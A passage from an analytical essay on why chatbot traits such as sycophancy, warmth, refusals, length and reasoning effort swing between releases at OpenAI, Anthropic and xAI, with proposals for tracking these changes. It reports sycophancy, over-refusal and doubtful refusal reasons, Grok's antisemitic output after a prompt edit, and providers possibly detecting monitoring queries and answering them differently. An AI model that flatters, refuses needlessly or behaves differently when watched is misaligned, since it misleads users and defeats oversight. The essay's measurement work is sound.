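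Balanced data doesn't always work, though. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) distinguishes giving in to mere insistence from correcting a wrong answer in response to evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist insistence reduced giving in by 33 points, but it also reduced justified changes by about 50. Training on both goals mostly fixed this. But across four models and four datasets, resistance to insistence and responsiveness to evidence still didn't improve together in seven of the 16 combinations.

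The same resistance training did not have this drawback on a set of questions about obscure facts, where Llama gave in less and made justified changes more often. Qwen3 8B, which seldom gave in before the training, gave in more often on all four datasets afterward. A developer can't assume that the same fix will have the same effect on a different model or different questions, which makes it harder to decide how strongly to correct.

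A system prompt can overcorrect as well. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in 500 scenarios where a simulated user keeps pressing for agreement. An AI judge scored sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings and respected their choices. Telling the models to prioritize accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but they became cold or dismissive more often. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so these failures are probably rarer in everyday use. Still, a developer who tracked only the sycophancy score would see an improvement and learn about the coldness later, from complaints.

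### Tastes that respond to the model

Using a model can also change users' tastes. People who talk to a very warm model every day may get tired of it, or get used to it and find other models cold. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory for models that change the data on which developers later train their successors. In one of its examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to people it considers likely to default, and the higher rate makes them more likely to default.

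They study repeated retraining, in which each new model is the best fit to the data produced under the previous one. Under their assumptions, this process is certain to settle if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. β limits how fast the slope of the loss, the error that training tries to minimize, changes when the data or the model changes. γ is the smallest upward curvature of the loss around its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks to zero with repeated retraining. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

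Suppose a chatbot's developer always sets warmth to the average ideal that users reported under the previous release, and that this ideal moves by s points for every point of warmth. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so the condition is that s lies between −1 and 1. If users get used to warmth, s is positive, and as long as it is below 1 the model approaches a stable level from one side. If they tire of warmth, s is negative. With s = −0.6, a release 10 points above the stable level is followed by one 6 points below it and then one 3.6 points above it, just as with a gain of 1.6. This happens without any mistake in measurement or correction, because each release matches what users wanted when they were asked.

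Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which retraining never settles. The model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. The retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0, although always predicting one half would give a smaller error.

Smaller steps can reduce the swings. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) analyzes partial retraining, which in a simple case has the same form of equation as the gain model. If s is −1.2, the swings grow by 20% per release when a developer moves all the way to each reported ideal. If the developer moves only halfway, the gain is 1.1 and the swings shrink by 90% per release.

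If tastes respond to the model people have been using, the same people could vote for a friendly answer over a brief one after months with a cool model, and for the brief one after months with a warm model. Under fixed cyclic preferences, the result would be the same in both cases. Responsive tastes also need only one scale and can reverse a trait at every release, whereas a rotation among three types of answer moves a trait in the same direction for at least two rounds near the balance point.

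The theory leaves out users' memories, because it assumes that a model has the same effect whenever the developer deploys it. Someone who found GPT-5 cold after a year with GPT-4o might have liked it as a first chatbot. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on simulated loan applicants, so their results don't show how large s is for chatbots, or even whether it is positive or negative.

### How well this explains ChatGPT's changes

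The episode that best fits overcorrection came in August 2025, when OpenAI released a much less sycophantic GPT-5, heard complaints that it was cold, and made it warmer. OpenAI tested for sycophancy but not warmth, so it could easily have missed a side effect like coldness.

A delay may have contributed. Like release 3 in the delayed series, GPT-5 reduced flattery again after the April rollback had already reduced it. But OpenAI may have thought the restored GPT-4o was still too sycophantic, in which case it wasn't correcting the same fault twice.

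OpenAI may later have gone too far in restoring warmth. In March 2026 it admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" or overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2's reply began with an assurance that they weren't broken. GPT-5.3's reply left this out. However, unwanted reassurance isn't the same as too much warmth, and OpenAI published no measurements linking it to the changes made after GPT-5.

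OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer soon after GPT-5's launch and again with GPT-5.1. This rules out the simplest version of the account, in which a gain above 1 with no delay would have reversed direction at the second step. A gain below 1 or a delayed fix could produce two increases in a row, but that match is weak evidence for the account because a model with a freely chosen gain, delay and target can fit almost any short series.

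Other steps don't fit the overcorrection explanation at all. In OpenAI's account, the flattery of April 2025 was a side effect of several training changes, not an attempt to make a cold model warmer. The rollback wasn't an overcorrection either, because restoring an old version can't make the model less flattering than that version was.

The change in answer length is also hard to explain as a correction to user complaints. GPT-5.5 Instant gave longer answers to health questions than GPT-5.3 Instant, even though OpenAI was promising shorter answers at the time. Emoji use rose between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3, though OpenAI reported no complaints about too few emoji.

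In the March announcement, OpenAI also said it was working to keep ChatGPT's personality more consistent across updates. In the gain model, this would mean smaller corrections. OpenAI announced further changes to ChatGPT's tone in May, June and August, but without warmth scores, nobody outside the company can tell whether these changes were smaller than the earlier ones.

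## Separate product decisions, settings and faults

Cyclic preferences and overcorrection both require one release to lead to the next, but many documented reversals don't require that link. For example, a company lowers a setting to save time and then restores it, or an engineer introduces a fault and a colleague fixes it.

### Thinking time and reasoning effort

Developers influence how long a reasoning model thinks before it answers. In early 2026, ChatGPT's thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking included Light, Standard and Extended. On January 10, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for Light and Standard because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, and it accidentally reduced Extended too. On February 3 it made another small cut to Standard, and on February 4 it restored Extended to its earlier level.

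Over 25 days, thinking time fell twice on Standard and once on Light, while on Extended it fell and was then restored. Someone who tested only one setting would have found a reversal on Extended or a steady decline on Standard. OpenAI restored Extended to fix a mistake, not because it had reconsidered how long the model should think. The company didn't publish the size of the cuts.

Besides affecting speed, a cut in thinking time might raise or lower a model's rate of unnecessary refusals. In Anthropic's tests, thinking lowered that rate in Opus 4.1 and raised it in Opus 4.5.

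Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar change to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. When Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, Anthropic set the default reasoning effort to high, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4 Anthropic changed the default to medium, which had scored slightly lower in the company's tests but was much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 Anthropic changed it back to high.

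Complaints caused this return, but Anthropic went back to a level it had already used, so it didn't have to guess how large the fix should be and couldn't overshoot.

### Changes to length withdrawn for other reasons

Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls (steps such as running a program) and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal testing and released the limit with Opus 4.7 on April 16. It then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

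The o4-mini update that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025 after a rise in content flags followed the same pattern. OpenAI had meant the update to improve the length of responses, but didn't say whether that meant making them longer or shorter, or why flags rose. Flags may have risen because there was more text to flag in longer responses, or because the training made the model less cautious.

The reasons for the changes in these two cases were coding quality and content flags. The company didn't report in either case that answers had become too short or too long. Someone who tracked only length might see it change and change back, and wrongly conclude that the developer had overcorrected.

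### Three problems in Claude Code

The third problem in Anthropic's account was a bug. On March 26, Anthropic made a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a session had been idle for over an hour, so that the session would be cheaper to resume. The bug cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

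The table shows how the three problems overlapped for someone using Opus 4.6 with the default settings and returning to an idle session.

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Old reasoning | Length limit | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | High | Kept | No | 0 |
| March 4–25 | Medium | Kept | No | 1 |
| March 26–April 6 | Medium | Lost | No | 2 |
| April 7–9 | High | Lost | No | 1 |
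| April 10–15 | High | Kept | No | 0 |
| April 16–19 | High | Kept | Yes | 1 |
| From April 20 | High | Kept | No | 0 |

This person could have seen quality fall, recover, fall again and recover again in less than seven weeks. The recovery in early April didn't cause the second fall, although the sequence looks like an oscillation. The length limit was part of Anthropic's work to prepare Claude Code for Opus 4.7, which had begun a few weeks before the launch.

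All three changes were meant to save time or tokens. This shared motive makes further changes of the same kind more likely, but it doesn't make one change lead to the next.

The bug did not affect users who never left a session idle, and the change of default did not affect those who had chosen high effort. None of the three problems affected API users. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

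### Infrastructure faults in 2025

Faults in the machines and software that run a model can also change its answers. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from August 5 to September 4, and its effect grew from August 29. Another bug affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5.

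InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's later analysis, which identified three faults. The first was a routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The second, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, corrupted some output from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. The third, a bug in the compiler that translates the model's program for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

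In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. If 10% of answers normally fail some test and half of the affected answers fail it, the overall failure rate would rise to 16.4%. Most users would notice nothing, a few would find the model much worse, and a test with 35 prompts would probably not detect the change.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so two people using a model with the same name on the same day could get answers of different quality. Anthropic found that each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports it received were confusing and had no obvious single cause.

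### Routing

In October 2025, OpenAI moved conversations with distressed users from its reasoning models to an updated GPT-5 Instant, saying that the faster model now handled them just as well. The change applied to users who had selected GPT-5's automatic mode or a model without reasoning.

For someone who had selected a fast model, a fast model first answered such conversations, then a reasoning model did, and then a fast model did again. Waiting times probably rose and fell accordingly. But the second fast model was different from the first, because OpenAI had trained it with guidance from mental health experts. Neither change would do more than barely affect average scores on ordinary prompts.

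OpenAI introduced automatic routing to reasoning models with GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it for free users and Go subscribers on December 11, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. After that, GPT-5.2 Instant answered their questions by default, including hard ones that OpenAI would previously have sent to a reasoning model.

### Written policy

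Models may change before or after the Model Spec does, so the exact date of a Spec revision isn't enough to explain a change in behavior. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually aims the document zero to three months ahead of the present. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach something that contradicts it.

The document can also lag behind the models. Stock refusals almost disappeared in GPT-5, but OpenAI did not add safe completion to the document until September 12, 2025, five weeks after the model's launch. The update may therefore have described a change that had already begun.

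Removing a rule doesn't necessarily change behavior either. An older version of the Model Spec advised models to show their work before answering calculation problems. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its newer models learn this through reinforcement learning, and in August it removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning. Someone who read only the Model Spec could mistake such a removal for a reversal in behavior, even if the models kept showing their work.

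The October 29, 2026 revision is harder to interpret. OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance and reorganized the document around five values, which Releasebot lists as following what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to make their own choices, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that some of the removed text was about more than style, since "love humanity" and "be curious" had been whole sections. But Mowshowitz also finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, which gives little reason to expect a sharp change in behavior.

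On the same day, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for some users. It doesn't connect the two changes in its notices, so as far as outsiders can tell, the shared date is a coincidence.

A new policy can also change a model's score without changing the model. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec and acknowledges that judging older models by newer policies has a small effect on the results. If OpenAI changed a rule and later changed it back, an unchanged model could pass, fail and pass again.

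### Edits to Grok's prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok provides the best evidence that edits to a system prompt can reverse a model's behavior. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that an update over the first weekend of July 2025 told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday, July 8, Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic stereotypes. xAI removed the instruction that day.

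The New York Times later measured the effect of such edits. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the answers had become more conservative since May, moved clearly to the left right after the July incident, and moved back within days.

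This method can show what the prompts do if the underlying model was the same in every run. It can't show exactly what people on X saw in July, because xAI was also due to release a new version of Grok on July 9.

FlowingData (2025) quotes the Times as finding that by July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, but about a third to the left, mostly on social issues. A single political score would hide these opposite shifts.

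xAI gave a different explanation for the antisemitic posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as blaming an update to other code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Both the code and the new instruction were in place when the worst posts appeared, so the timing can't show how much each contributed.

Sources disagree about the next edit. The Decoder reports that on July 15 xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* describes a mid-July edit that removed this permission. xAI may have edited separate prompts for different versions of Grok. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the July 15 edit shouldn't count as another reversal.

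Some edits were one employee's decision rather than company policy. In February 2025, an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin as saying that the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. xAI reverted the edit after users pointed it out, which reversed the change in Grok's answers.

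The July edits may still have involved a feedback loop. Musk, who owns xAI, had complained publicly about Grok's answers and promised to fix them, so some of the edits look like repeated corrections toward one target. The Times's test shows that the prompts could change the answers, but not why xAI chose them.

### Lawsuits, governments and computing cost

Companies also respond to outside pressure. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" as one of its goals. The threat of lawsuits therefore plausibly affects how its models behave, but this doesn't link a particular lawsuit to a particular release. OpenAI didn't mention any lawsuit in its late 2025 notices about distress, teenagers and refusals, so a claim that a lawsuit caused a change would be based only on the dates.

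The same is true of government pressure on xAI. NPR reported that Turkey had blocked some access to Grok and that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. xAI removed the instruction in the same few days, but users on X were also protesting, and the posts were embarrassing enough for xAI to act without government pressure.

The companies' own explanations provide somewhat better evidence about computing cost. Anthropic denies that it intentionally lowers quality because of demand, and it blamed the problems of August and September 2025 on bugs. In 2026, though, it deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort, partly because medium effort helped users stay within their usage limits. Anthropic explained the trade-off to users within Claude Code, but the change made the default slightly less capable.

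OpenAI's motives are less clear. It attributed the January cuts in thinking time to users' preference for speed, although shorter thinking also uses less computing power. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI ended automatic routing to reduce costs, but this is the outlet's interpretation. The Decoder reports that, after criticism, OpenAI raised paying users' quota for GPT-5's reasoning mode from a much lower level to 3,000 messages a week. Some users suspected that OpenAI was saving money, but their suspicion isn't evidence of its motive.

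Pressure to cut costs usually leads to less thinking and shorter answers. It could explain the first change in many reversals, but the change back needs another cause, such as complaints, cheaper computing or the discovery of a mistake.

### How separate causes can look like a cycle

Faults are especially likely to look like an oscillation because companies fix the ones they find. Each fault lowers quality and each fix raises it again, so three faults that don't overlap make quality fall and rise three times, with five turning points.

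Suppose three faults start on random days in a year and each lasts ten days. The chance that none overlap is

(1 − 20/365)³ = 0.84

So someone who tests every day has an 84% chance of seeing strict alternation across seven successive levels of quality. If the seven levels varied independently around a constant average, the chance would be only 11%. Strict alternation is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop when temporary faults are plausible.

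This argument works for traits that faults usually move in one direction, such as coding quality, but less well for warmth, which a fault could raise or lower. If one temporary change raises warmth and the next lowers it, warmth rises, falls, falls again and rises, so its direction doesn't strictly alternate.

Changes to different traits can also look like flip-flopping when taken together. Between January 10 and February 10, 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2's thinking time on three dates and the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant on two. OpenAI described only one of these changes, the restoration of Extended thinking, as undoing an earlier one, but someone who used both models might reasonably feel that ChatGPT kept changing back and forth.

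Product decisions are also frequent enough that one will often fall near an unrelated change in behavior. OpenAI's Model Release Notes have 11 dated entries from January 22 to March 18, 2026, including retirements of old models. On 46 of those 56 days, OpenAI had published an entry that day or within the previous seven days. If a model's behavior had changed on a random day in this period, there would have been an 82% chance of finding a recent entry, even if it had nothing to do with the change.

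"Product decisions" can explain any sequence of changes in a trait if each change may have its own cause. Six successive changes, each up or down, can form 64 patterns. If this explanation gives no reason to expect one pattern over another, each has a probability of 1/64.

Simple overcorrection, with a gain between 1 and 2 and no delay, allows only the two strictly alternating patterns, so each has a probability of 1/2. If the trait alternates six times, that result is 32 times more likely under overcorrection than under the vague appeal to product decisions. Two consecutive moves in the same direction would rule out this form of overcorrection, unless they were due to measurement error, but no pattern could count against the vague explanation.

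An explanation that names a specific product decision can be tested. If the length limit shortened Claude Code's answers, API users should have seen no change between April 16 and April 20, and the same model should give longer answers without the limit. If OpenAI restored only Extended on February 4, Light and Standard should have stayed at their lower levels. The Times did this kind of test when it ran Grok with its old prompts.

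## How tracking over time could tell the explanations apart

For most releases, nobody can rerun the old system as the New York Times did with Grok's prompts, so researchers have to collect evidence while each release is still in use. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system that collects this evidence for refusals.

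Researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and added 20 that China's censors often block online. They matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and saved one version of each page, so that later edits couldn't affect the results. Every two weeks, a program puts "repeat after me" in front of each text and sends it to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's chatbot also gets a Chinese translation. The program records a refusal if the answer contains a phrase from a list, such as "I can't repeat", or if the system returns a safety error. A public website shows the results for each topic.

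Encyclopedia text is mostly harmless, so the refusal rates were low. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the texts, DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and GPT-4.1 3.9%. Dai and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 refuses less than GPT-4.1, as OpenAI had said. But 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models' rates are a little over 1%. Length may not have been the real reason, though, because GPT-4.1 refused the article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated longer articles in more than 380 cases.

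AI Watchman detected two changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on September 3, but Dai and colleagues write that they can only speculate about a connection.

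These percentages are based on very few pages. Each topic has at most ten, so the change on Israel involved no more than four, and GPT-5's change on abortion came from two. AI Watchman also sends each page only once per round, and models don't always give the same answer. Over the study, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 173 pages in some rounds but repeated them in others.

To check the abortion result, the researchers sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, evading the request in the other 12. It never refused the control page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. If an unchanged model refuses a page 75% of the time, three single tests will show a switch and a switch back in 19% of cases.

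The reruns confirm that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages in September. They can't show how much the probability of refusal had risen, because nobody had run the same pages 100 times in August. A tracker therefore needs repeated runs in every round. Even without repeats, one round cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, so weekly rounds of all three for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300.

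The scoring also had to change. GPT-5 needed an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases, and from August 15 the program retried texts that a model had called too long, using only the first 19,000 characters. A phrase list misses evasions. In February 2025 DeepSeek refused to repeat text about Taiwan, and in April it replaced the text with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". Matching phrases would show this as a fall in refusals, although DeepSeek didn't repeat the text either time.

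Both changes that AI Watchman detected were increases. Neither is a reversal unless the rates later fell.

### Measuring sycophancy and detecting silent changes

The nearest equivalent for sycophancy is Keough's *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which tested eight versions of Google's Gemini with 350 prompts designed to draw out flattery or agreement. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic. The Flash models averaged 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.71 in 2.5 and 1.53 in 3.0. With over a thousand answers per model, sampling error is unlikely to explain this measured reversal.

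The main doubt is whether the same model judged every answer. Keough used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, but the program could switch to Gemini 2.5 Pro when it ran out of quota, and it didn't log which model scored each answer. Keough found no sudden shift in the judge's voting, but calls this weak evidence against a switch. The study also tested all the models within about two months, so it shows how they compared at the end of 2025, not how each behaved at launch.

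Other trackers detect that a model has changed without measuring how. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little, but their averages shift after even one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost 14 cents a year.

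The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that other companies host. They found none in OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, although Microsoft's version of GPT-4o did change. This suggests that OpenAI kept the models behind those 19 names stable. The result doesn't extend to ChatGPT, which doesn't provide these probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter provided them.

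In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by looking for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer. A tiny change in the model shifts how often each word appears, so the change can be detected from the answers alone. They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

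A detected change in behavior may not involve new weights. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the spread of answers with that of an earlier set, called a fingerprint. The monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

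These detectors don't show whether a model became warmer or stricter, but they use few enough resources to run all the time and could signal when to run a full behavioral test. Stored fingerprints could also help explain why a behavior has returned to its earlier level. If the fingerprint matches the earlier one too, the company has probably restored the old model. If it doesn't, the company has probably trained or instructed a new model to behave like the old one. To check for a match, researchers would have to compare each fingerprint with all the earlier ones, whereas Leshin and colleagues' monitor compares it only with the latest baseline.

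### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what a tracker should find under each explanation.

| Explanation | Order of states | Timing | Links between behaviors | Synchrony across developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No fixed order; ordinary values tend to follow extremes | Unrelated to complaints or decisions | No stable pattern | Coincidence only |
| Cyclic preferences with on-policy data | Three or more styles in a fixed order | Depends on the number of training rounds | Traits of one style rise together, and the styles peak in turn | Same order of styles, at different times |
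| Overcorrection | One side of a target, then the other | Follows complaints or bad test results | A fix to one trait disturbs another, which then needs its own fix | Only after a shared alarm |
| Changing tastes | One side, then the other, as users' wishes shift | Depends on how long people use each release | Affects only traits that users notice | Likely if people use several chatbots |
| Separate decisions | No fixed order; fixing a fault restores the old level | Matches a particular decision, fault or fix | Depends on what was changed | Only after a shared event, such as a new law |

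We can't tell these explanations apart by the period, the time from one peak to the next. Values that are unconnected from one release to the next peak every three releases on average, and so does a training loop with three styles and very strong updates. Overcorrection with a delay of one release can produce a period of about seven releases. A loop that takes 13 rounds to complete a cycle would have nearly the same period if each release contained two rounds.

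A better use of the table is to predict each release before it comes out. Supporters of the overcorrection explanation would use complaints about the current release to predict the direction of the next change. Supporters of the cyclic preferences explanation would test which style people prefer to the current one and predict a move toward it.

These predictions must do better than the simple rule that a trait will move back toward the middle. If a trait's values in successive releases are independent, and the current release is warmer than 80% of releases would be, the next one will be cooler with probability 80%. Averaged over all possible levels, the rule is right 75% of the time, so five correct predictions in a row would happen 24% of the time even if no mechanism caused the reversals. It takes eleven in a row to bring this below 5%, which is almost two years at one release every two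 months.

It is also easy to read too much into models changing at the same time. If four developers' models each become warmer or cooler at random, all four will move in the same direction one time in eight. A change in a shared grader can also move every model's score at once, so anyone tracking the models needs to rule this out before looking for a common cause.

### A fixed panel with a control

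The study would start with a fixed panel of prompts covering refusals, length, warmth and sycophancy. Weidener and colleagues set a good example with RefusalBench by freezing their risk-matched prompts in a public archive before testing any model. But the study should keep part of its panel private, because Chauvin and colleagues warned in 2025 that a provider could recognize monitoring queries and give consistent answers only to those.

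The panel should include tests that penalize opposite mistakes. Pulipaka and colleagues used 390 of their 500 scenarios to test for sycophancy and 110 to test whether models gave users support when it was appropriate. Telling the models to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but on the support scenarios it raised GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%.

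*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers a way to measure sycophancy that depends less on the grader's standards. For each of 30 decisions, such as how much money to give to a stranger, it compares a chatbot's first replies to two fixed opening messages in which the user leans opposite ways. With an ordinary system prompt, the reply was 23 percentage points more likely to mention an argument for one side if the user leaned that way. A grader that finds too many arguments in every reply does so for both versions, so most of its bias cancels out.

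Researchers should run the panel through both the API and the chat product, because the same model can behave differently in each. The chat tests would have to be smaller. In their study of delusions, Kirgis and colleagues had assistants copy every message into ChatGPT by hand, using new subscriber accounts and temporary chats so that earlier conversations couldn't affect the answers. The chat tests would also need both free and paid accounts, which can receive different versions of the same model.

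An open-weight model that never changes can serve as a control for the grader. In every round, it answers the same prompts with the same settings, and the current grader scores its answers. If its measured refusal rate rises by four points, the grading is almost certainly at fault. Researchers should run this model on their own computers because a version hosted by another company may change. When Leshin and colleagues monitored the open-weight model Kimi K2 in November 2025, the version hosted by its developer, Moonshot, never changed, but nearly every fingerprint of the version hosted by DeepInfra triggered an alarm.

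If the control always refuses bluntly, its scores won't show that a new grader is worse at recognizing polite refusals. A safer method is to save every answer and have the new grader rescore them all. Changes of grader are hard to avoid even within a single study. Weidener and colleagues didn't want any judge to score a model from its own company. One of their three usual judges was Nvidia's, so when they added an Nvidia model, they scored it with one of the other two judges and a model from Meta.

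The archive also matters because companies retire old models. OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT six months after launching it, so nobody can now collect new answers from it there. Each saved answer should come with its date, interface, settings and grader, plus the system prompt if the company publishes it.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a model's refusal rate rises from 10% to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with a separate sample of prompts for each release, a tester needs

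n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

prompts per release. A reversal requires detecting the fall as well. If the rate returns to 10% in the third release, samples of this size will detect both changes only about 69% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 2,200 prompts per release.

Using the same prompts for every release can reduce the number of prompts needed, because only prompts whose outcome changes affect the comparison. If 5% of the prompts switch from answered to refused and 2% switch the other way, about 610 prompts are enough to detect the rise. But if each release refused a random selection of prompts, almost 12% would switch from answered to refused and 9% the other way, and the tester would again need nearly 1,800. Running each prompt several times helps separate prompts on which the model's behavior changed from those it refuses only some of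 the time.

AI Watchman's 3,121 texts are enough to detect a three-point change in the overall rate, but the ten pages on a single topic can reveal only very large changes. A tracker could use the full set as a screen, then run many more prompts on any topic where the rate seems to have changed. It would need to have prepared those extra prompts and recorded earlier answers to them, or it would have the same problem as the abortion reruns.

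### Letting the same people compare every release

Several explanations can fit even a precise series of measurements, because it shows only what the models did. A more direct test is to ask people which release they prefer. Researchers would take archived answers from three or more releases and have the same people compare every pair, without telling them which release each answer came from.

If three successive releases are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the explanation based on cyclic preferences predicts that most people prefer 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and 1 to 3. If most people instead preferred 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, their preferences would still be cyclic, but training could not have been following them, because most people would have preferred the earlier release at each update.

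If overcorrection is the cause, there should be a stable favorite between the two extremes. If release 1 was too warm, release 2 too cool and release 3 moderate, most people should prefer release 3 to both of the others. If all three were extreme, researchers would need to add a moderate version, for example by rewriting some of the answers. A stable favorite would be evidence against a cycle as the cause, but it wouldn't prove overcorrection, since people would also prefer a repaired model to a faulty one.

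The same people must judge all the pairs, on the same prompts, because otherwise differences between groups or topics could create a false cycle. The researchers should also choose prompts that all the releases answered correctly, because newer models usually know more and people might prefer them for that reason, whatever their style. To have an 80% chance of confirming a cycle in which each majority is only 55%, the study would need roughly 1,200 people, each judging one set of three answers.

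To test whether tastes change, the researchers would also need to assign people at random to use a warm or a cool release for several weeks, then have both groups compare the same answers. If the warm-release group then chooses the cool answer more often than the other group does, its members have tired of warmth; if less often, they have got used to it. If preferences are fixed, cyclic or not, the two groups should choose alike. About 390 people per group would be enough to distinguish a 55% rate of choosing the cool answer from a 45% rate.

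*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* shows that part of this tracking is practical. Its 1,510 participants each talked to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 without knowing which model they had. After each conversation, they said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation, and for a random 1% of them a choice of this kind took effect. But each conversation lasted at most four minutes, far too short for someone to get tired of a style. A study lasting weeks would need both releases to remain available, or warm and cool versions of an open-weight model that the researchers had trained themselves.

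### An experiment with open weights

Comparisons between releases can show that users have cyclic preferences, but not that training on a model's own answers turns those preferences into an oscillation. Researchers can test this with an open-weight model. Chen, He and colleagues applied their update rule only to lists of numbers, so it isn't known whether a real language model would behave the same way.

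The researchers would train a model to give friendly, brief or thorough answers in equal shares. In each round, a program would compare sampled answers and choose friendly over brief, brief over thorough, and thorough over friendly, each 70% of the time. The next version would learn from these choices. The experiment would vary the share of sampled answers that come from the current version (the on-policy share), and the rest would come from the original, evenly mixed model.

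The table gives the theory's predictions for identity preference optimization when the update strength β is 8 and the current model has a weight of 0.9 in the reference policy.

| On-policy share | Small deviation from equal shares, per round | Rounds per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Grows 29% | 8 |
| 50% | Grows 1% | 13 |
| 25% | Shrinks 7% | 25 |
| 0% | Shrinks 10% | No cycle |

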